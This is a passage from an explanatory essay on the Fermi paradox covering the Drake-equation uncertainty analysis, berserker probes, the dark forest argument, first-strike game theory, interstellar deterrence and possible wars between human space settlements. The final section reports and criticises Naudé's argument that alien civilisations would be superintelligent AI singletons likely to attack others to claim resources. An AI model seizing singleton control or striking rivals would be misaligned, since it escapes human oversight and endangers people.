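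It is also unclear why so many AIs would object to expansion. Sergey Popov argued in a 2026 article that rational AIs would drop projects that people had wanted for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that an AI might still want backups in case of a local disaster. If it faced a 1% chance of losing everything and backups would prevent this, they would be worth up to 1% of its resources. A 10 kg probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light would need far less, about the energy that sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space in nine hours. He therefore thinks the simplest explanation is that no civilisation capable of this arose near enough to reach us. His hypothesis is hard to test from a distance, though a careful search of the Moon and asteroids for small, inactive machines would help.

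### Whether there is anything to explain

All these explanations assume that the galaxy should be full of civilisations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) traces this expectation to using a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation.

Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the mistake with nine unknown factors, each anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Taking the middle value of 0.1 for each gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But several factors might be much smaller than 0.1, and their product can then be tiny. When each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy turns out empty about 21% of the time. The average is still about 100 civilisations per galaxy, but a few crowded galaxies account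 for much of it.

Scientific uncertainty about the real factors is far greater, especially about how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues allow that rate to vary over many tens of orders of magnitude. Before accounting for the silence, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for it raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6%, and the second to between 39% and 85%. The lowest estimates are based on failed searches for signals around nearby stars, and the highest on the absence of any settlement here.

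If they are right, we can learn very little about AI from the silence. It lowers their middle estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but it lowers their middle estimate of how long civilisations last by at most a factor of 2. The silence is therefore mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that something will soon destroy us or stop us from expanding through space.

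The result depends on how little biologists know about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion about our own future could change if the uncertainty about the earlier steps fell below about seven orders of magnitude. If a spacecraft found microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth, the origin of life would look much easier. The obstacle would then have to be a later step, such as the evolution of complex cells or intelligence, or something that happens to civilisations after they build machines like ours.

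## Civilisations that strike first

A civilisation expanding through space might destroy its neighbours without noticing them, or do so deliberately because it feared what they could become.

### Lethal probes

In *The Great Silence* (1983), a review of answers to the Fermi paradox, the astronomer and novelist David Brin described how a civilisation might have built self-copying probes to find and destroy other civilisations, perhaps by listening for their first radio signals. The probes could go on copying themselves and killing long after their builders had died out. Brin pointed out that this would have to happen only once to silence the galaxy, even if life were common and space travel easy. Writers also call this the Berserker hypothesis, after the killing machines in Fred Saberhagen's novels.

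The main objection is that the probes should have reached Earth by now. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded in 2013 that even probes that copied themselves slowly would very probably have found and destroyed us. A defender could answer that the probes attack only when they detect radio signals. But Korhonen argues in *MAD with aliens?* (2013) that waiting for the victim to develop technology is a deeply flawed strategy, because machines already in place could have struck earlier.

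Earth has been leaking strong radio signals for roughly 90 years. If a hostile probe within 30 light years had heard the first of them and set off at half the speed of light, it would have arrived by now. Our survival is therefore good evidence against a probe at every nearby star. It doesn't rule out probes stationed hundreds of light years apart, though it is hard to see why machines that copy themselves easily would leave gaps that large.

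### The dark forest argument

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) gives a reason for killing strangers without any malice. It compares the universe to a forest at night, full of armed hunters who keep quiet and shoot whatever they find. Unlike Brin's probes, the hunters may leave many civilisations alive, but only the ones that hide. The argument has four premises:

1. Every civilisation puts its own survival first.
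2. Civilisations keep growing, but the universe contains a fixed amount of matter.
3. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, or of what the other believes about its own.
4. A weak neighbour may overtake you before your next message arrives.

The novel concludes that a civilisation should hide, and should destroy any other that it detects.

The first two premises resemble Lane's more general argument, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, that aliens would seek survival and resources whatever their ultimate goals. But wanting resources is not a reason to take a neighbour's. Korhonen points out that a civilisation able to live on starships must already know how to recycle nearly everything, and could do the same at home with less energy and danger than a raid would involve. Finite matter would become a reason to fight only once the unclaimed stars were running out.

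The third premise is stronger. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue in *A Game of Stars* (2018) that people can learn an unknown language only by watching how its speakers use it in particular situations, so an exchange of radio signals could never become a real conversation. Perhaps mathematics would allow a little more understanding than they expect. But even if both sides understood a promise of peace, the commitment problem would remain, because neither could be sure that the other would keep it.

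Distance also supports the fourth premise. If two civilisations are 200 light years apart, sending a question and receiving the answer takes 400 years, and 400 years ago humans had no steam engines. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which travellers approaching Earth at 99.9999995% of the speed of light would see our whole civilisation develop in less than a year of their own time. This would give them a strong motive to hide or send lethal probes. Few civilisations are likely to be in this position, since each kilogram of such a ship carries more energy than humanity uses in a year.

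Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that a civilisation should strike. An attack that failed or attracted attention could put the attacker in more danger than leaving its neighbour alone.

### When a first strike pays

*Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) presents a game in which an alien civilisation detects Earth and can strike it or do nothing. A strike always succeeds, brings the attacker no loss and removes a possible threat, so the aliens always strike. This result follows directly from the payoffs, and results vary more in a game where attacks can go wrong.

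Suppose two civilisations have found each other, and each must decide whether to strike. Surviving unharmed is worth 1 and destruction is worth 0. Let q be the chance that a strike destroys its target, r the share of the striker's civilisation that a surviving target destroys in revenge, and w the chance that a third party sees the strike and destroys the striker. Striking a neighbour that holds back is then worth

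S = (1 − w)(1 − (1 − q)r)

and the neighbour can expect 1 − q. If both decide to strike, suppose that each has an even chance of getting its attack in first. One civilisation's payoffs are:

| | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 1 | 1 − q |
| **It strikes** | S | (S + 1 − q) / 2 |

S is never more than 1, so nobody gains by attacking a neighbour that is certain to hold back. If the neighbour will strike with probability b, and c = 1 − S is the expected loss from striking first, a strike pays when

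b > 2c / (q + c).

| Chance that a strike succeeds (q) | Share lost to retaliation (r) | Chance that a third party destroys the striker (w) | A strike pays if the neighbour's chance of striking is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 95% | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| 95% | 100% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 80% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 60% | 100% | 20% | 93% |
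| 50% | 100% | 0% | never |

The first row shows the dark forest, where the slightest suspicion justifies an attack. Small doubts about whether an attack would succeed or stay secret sharply raise the level of suspicion needed to justify it. Retaliation deters an attacker much less if the attacker can lose only a tenth of its civilisation. The game leaves out trade and any other benefits of having a neighbour, which would make attacking less attractive.

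Two peaceful civilisations could still destroy each other. In the second row, striking is the better choice when the chance of being attacked is above 10%. If each side sees a 5% chance that the other is hostile, neither should strike. But if each also sees a 10% chance that a peaceful neighbour would strike out of fear, the total chance of attack rises to 14.5%, and both should strike. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis call this a Hobbesian trap. They conclude that contact with aliens is an underestimated existential risk, and that spreading information about a civilisation's location would be very dangerous.

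Kuusela and Roy (2024) argue in *Higher Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* that thinking about what the other side is thinking may make the trap worse. In their model, a strong civilisation may attack a growing one if it expects to lose its lead and doesn't know the other's intentions. However, attacks in the model happen without delay and always destroy a weaker target, which removes two of the best reasons to hesitate.

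### Deterrence between the stars

Korhonen, a Finnish researcher, argues that a civilisation gains no security by destroying a neighbour that poses no threat, and that if the neighbour does pose a threat, the attacker must also worry about revenge.

This is a little too simple, because the neighbour could be harmless now and dangerous in five centuries, as the dark forest argument supposes. Korhonen answers that the attacker can't see its neighbour as it is now. If the galaxy had a million evenly spread civilisations, they would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker's information would be at least 400 years out of date when its weapons arrived, and the victim might have spread to other worlds by then. The attacker could strike earlier if it looked for living planets instead of radio signals. But Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen, a sign of life, for over two billion years, and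 nobody has attacked the planet.

An attacker may also misjudge how advanced its target is. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees sails at a modern seaside resort and concludes that his war galleon faces no threat. An advanced civilisation might also imitate a primitive one to lure aggressors into revealing themselves. For this reason Korhonen thinks it is fairly safe to send messages to aliens, whereas Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis think contact is dangerous.

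Survivors are another danger to an attacker. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people could become seven billion in little more than 700 years if their numbers grew by 1% a year. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but that is still short for an attacker that wanted permanent safety. The survivors could take revenge without a large fleet, because a one-tonne spacecraft moving at half the speed of light carries energy equivalent to 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield that Korhonen gives for all the world's nuclear weapons.

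Korhonen combines the risks by multiplying four probabilities: that the attacker has found everything it must destroy, that its weapons hit, that they permanently end the victim's ability to retaliate, and that no other civilisation attacks in response. The attacker's chance of suffering a counterattack is 18.5% if each probability is 95%, and 34% if each is 90%. He thinks such odds would make most civilisations cautious, since nuclear powers on Earth hold back for fear of losing a few cities.

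Korhonen's calculation covers only the danger of striking, but a frightened civilisation would also consider the danger of holding back. In the game above, if retaliation destroys the striker, his 95% figures imply that striking is the better choice when the neighbour is more than 36% likely to attack. With his 90% figures, the threshold is 64%. His argument is therefore convincing against attacking a civilisation about which nothing is known, but less so against attacking a neighbour that already seems hostile.

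### Witnesses and unseen neighbours

A strike could also reveal the attacker to others. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses would be relatives of the victim or the attacker, such as colonies, which would have reason to see the attacker as a threat.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examines how much difference unseen civilisations could make. In one example, a civilisation knows that its neighbour will keep attacking it. Dam divides time into three steps and counts how many the civilisation lives to see. Striking gives it an average of 2.63 steps and doing nothing gives it 1.91, an advantage of 0.722. However, an unseen civilisation might punish the strike, or help a civilisation that held back, and this could make striking worse than doing nothing by almost 0.9. The civilisation can be confident that striking is better, whatever else it believes, only if the chance that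 an unseen civilisation will act is at most

0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9) ≈ 44.5%.

The threshold falls to about 4% if the civilisation plans for 200 further steps. In Dam's model, the threshold for any choice, including holding back, is below 50% unless the civilisation knows that the alternatives would destroy it. Above the threshold, some beliefs about unseen civilisations favour a different choice, but others still favour a strike. The result is therefore an objection to certainty about either striking first or peace.

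Attacking might even help a civilisation survive when there are others it cannot see. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks it at once. A much stronger enemy then aims elsewhere, because the striker may already be dead. The striker survives for an average of 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

In a game by Navarro and Pereau that Dam describes, every civilisation wants a discovered planet destroyed but would prefer another to do it. Having many such civilisations does not protect the planet. As their number grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 minus the ratio of the cost of attacking to the benefit. If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, the chance is about 90%. This result assumes that every civilisation wants the planet destroyed, which is disputed.

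*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) is more hopeful. If we found a civilisation nearby, we should infer that many more exist unseen, and that something may be preventing attacks. For example, one civilisation within 50 light years would suggest roughly 15 million in a galaxy of the size Korhonen assumes. But a single neighbour is weak evidence for so large a number. Successful hiding might also be what prevents attacks, in which case the neighbour we had found would be in danger, and we might be too.

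If civilisations do fight, the stronger one may not destroy the other. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer, 2024) simulates a galaxy with 200 habitable planets. When settlers reach an inhabited planet, the stronger side wins, where strength is fighting effectiveness multiplied by the square of the army's size. By this rule, 2,000 soldiers with an effectiveness of 0.3 defeat 3,000 with an effectiveness of 0.1, and 1,000 of the winners survive.

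In Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer's simulation, two civilisations that began at about the same time split the galaxy roughly in half. When one began earlier, it sometimes wiped out the other and sometimes left it with a few planets. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer compare the second outcome to a zoo, in which an advanced civilisation chooses to leave others alone, though the older civilisation in the simulation spared the younger one only because it had run out of expeditions or suitable planets nearby. The simulation also assumes that every encounter leads to a fight, so it can't be used to estimate how often civilisations would choose one.

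### War between human settlements

The neighbours that fear one another could all be human. According to the magazine Nautilus, some scientists think humans are much more likely to fight one another in space than to fight aliens. Émile Torres argued in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018) that settlers on different worlds would grow apart in biology, culture and politics, and that no government could keep the peace between them over such distances. Each settlement would then have reason to fear the others, as in the dark forest. The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a related case in *Dark Skies* (2020), focusing more on the solar system. Settlers who could deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. A rocky asteroid a kilometre wide, arriving at 20 kilometres a second, would release roughly ten times the energy of the world's nuclear weapons.

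Interstellar distance is a good defence against a first strike only if the weapon is slow. A missile launched from the nearest star at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to arrive, and the light from its launch would reach us 38 years before it. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would be about two weeks. Distance offers much less protection between planets of the same star.

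The other reply is that dispersal guards against extinction. If a single inhabited planet had a 10% chance each century of a disaster that killed everyone on it, ten settlements with independent risks would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of all dying in the same century. Wars would make the risks less independent, but even a 1% chance each century of a war that destroyed all ten would be smaller than the original 10%.

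The species could survive without peace, however. Ten settlements make 45 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 1% chance of going to war in a century, the chance of at least one war would be 36%. Torres and Deudney could be right that expansion would bring terrible wars, and their critics could also be right that some humans would survive them.

Human settlements would start with shared languages and detailed knowledge of one another, so the translation problem would be much less serious than with aliens. They might also deter attacks better, because an attacker would have to destroy many settlements, and those not yet hit would probably see the attack. These advantages would weaken if the settlements lost contact or changed greatly over thousands of years. Deudney's worry about the solar system is more immediate, because the weapons would be easier to build and the settlements would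 be too close together for distance to protect them.

### Naudé's argument that the aliens would be AIs

Naudé, an economist, adds that any advanced civilisation we meet would probably be an AI. His argument goes as follows:

1. AI on Earth will reach human ability, improve itself and become a superintelligence.
2. It will become a singleton, perhaps within forty years, and may eventually spread through the galaxy.
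3. Earth is not special, so the same should happen elsewhere.
4. Some other civilisations may have had a head start of hundreds of millions of years.
5. Any advanced civilisation we meet is therefore likely to be an AI.

He expects such an AI to threaten us, either because it follows the logic of the dark forest or because it wants to claim resources before its rivals do.

The first two steps are forecasts about a process that nobody has yet seen completed, and the third extends them to the whole universe from one unfinished case. Naudé's conclusion that we would meet machines is more plausible than his account of how they would arise, because it doesn't depend on all three steps. Machines are better suited to long voyages than living bodies, so the visitors that reached us could well be machines even if most civilisations remained biological.

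It is less clear that an AI would attack. Naudé's games leave out the possibility that an attack fails, provokes retaliation or is seen by others, risks that matter to an AI as much as to any other attacker. He also acknowledges that he may be projecting human motives onto AIs, which might prefer to cooperate or to avoid one another. They might even explore the galaxy with instruments good enough to make travel unnecessary.

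The weakest part of Naudé's argument is his recommendation to develop AI faster on Earth as a precaution. A century's progress would make little difference against a rival hundreds of millions of years ahead. The meeting may also be about 500 million years away, according to an estimate Naudé cites. If the aliens were equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, the chance of their arriving in any particular century would be one in five million. If hurrying added even one percentage point to the risk of an AI disaster on Earth, that added risk would be 50,000 times the chance of aliens arriving in the century saved.
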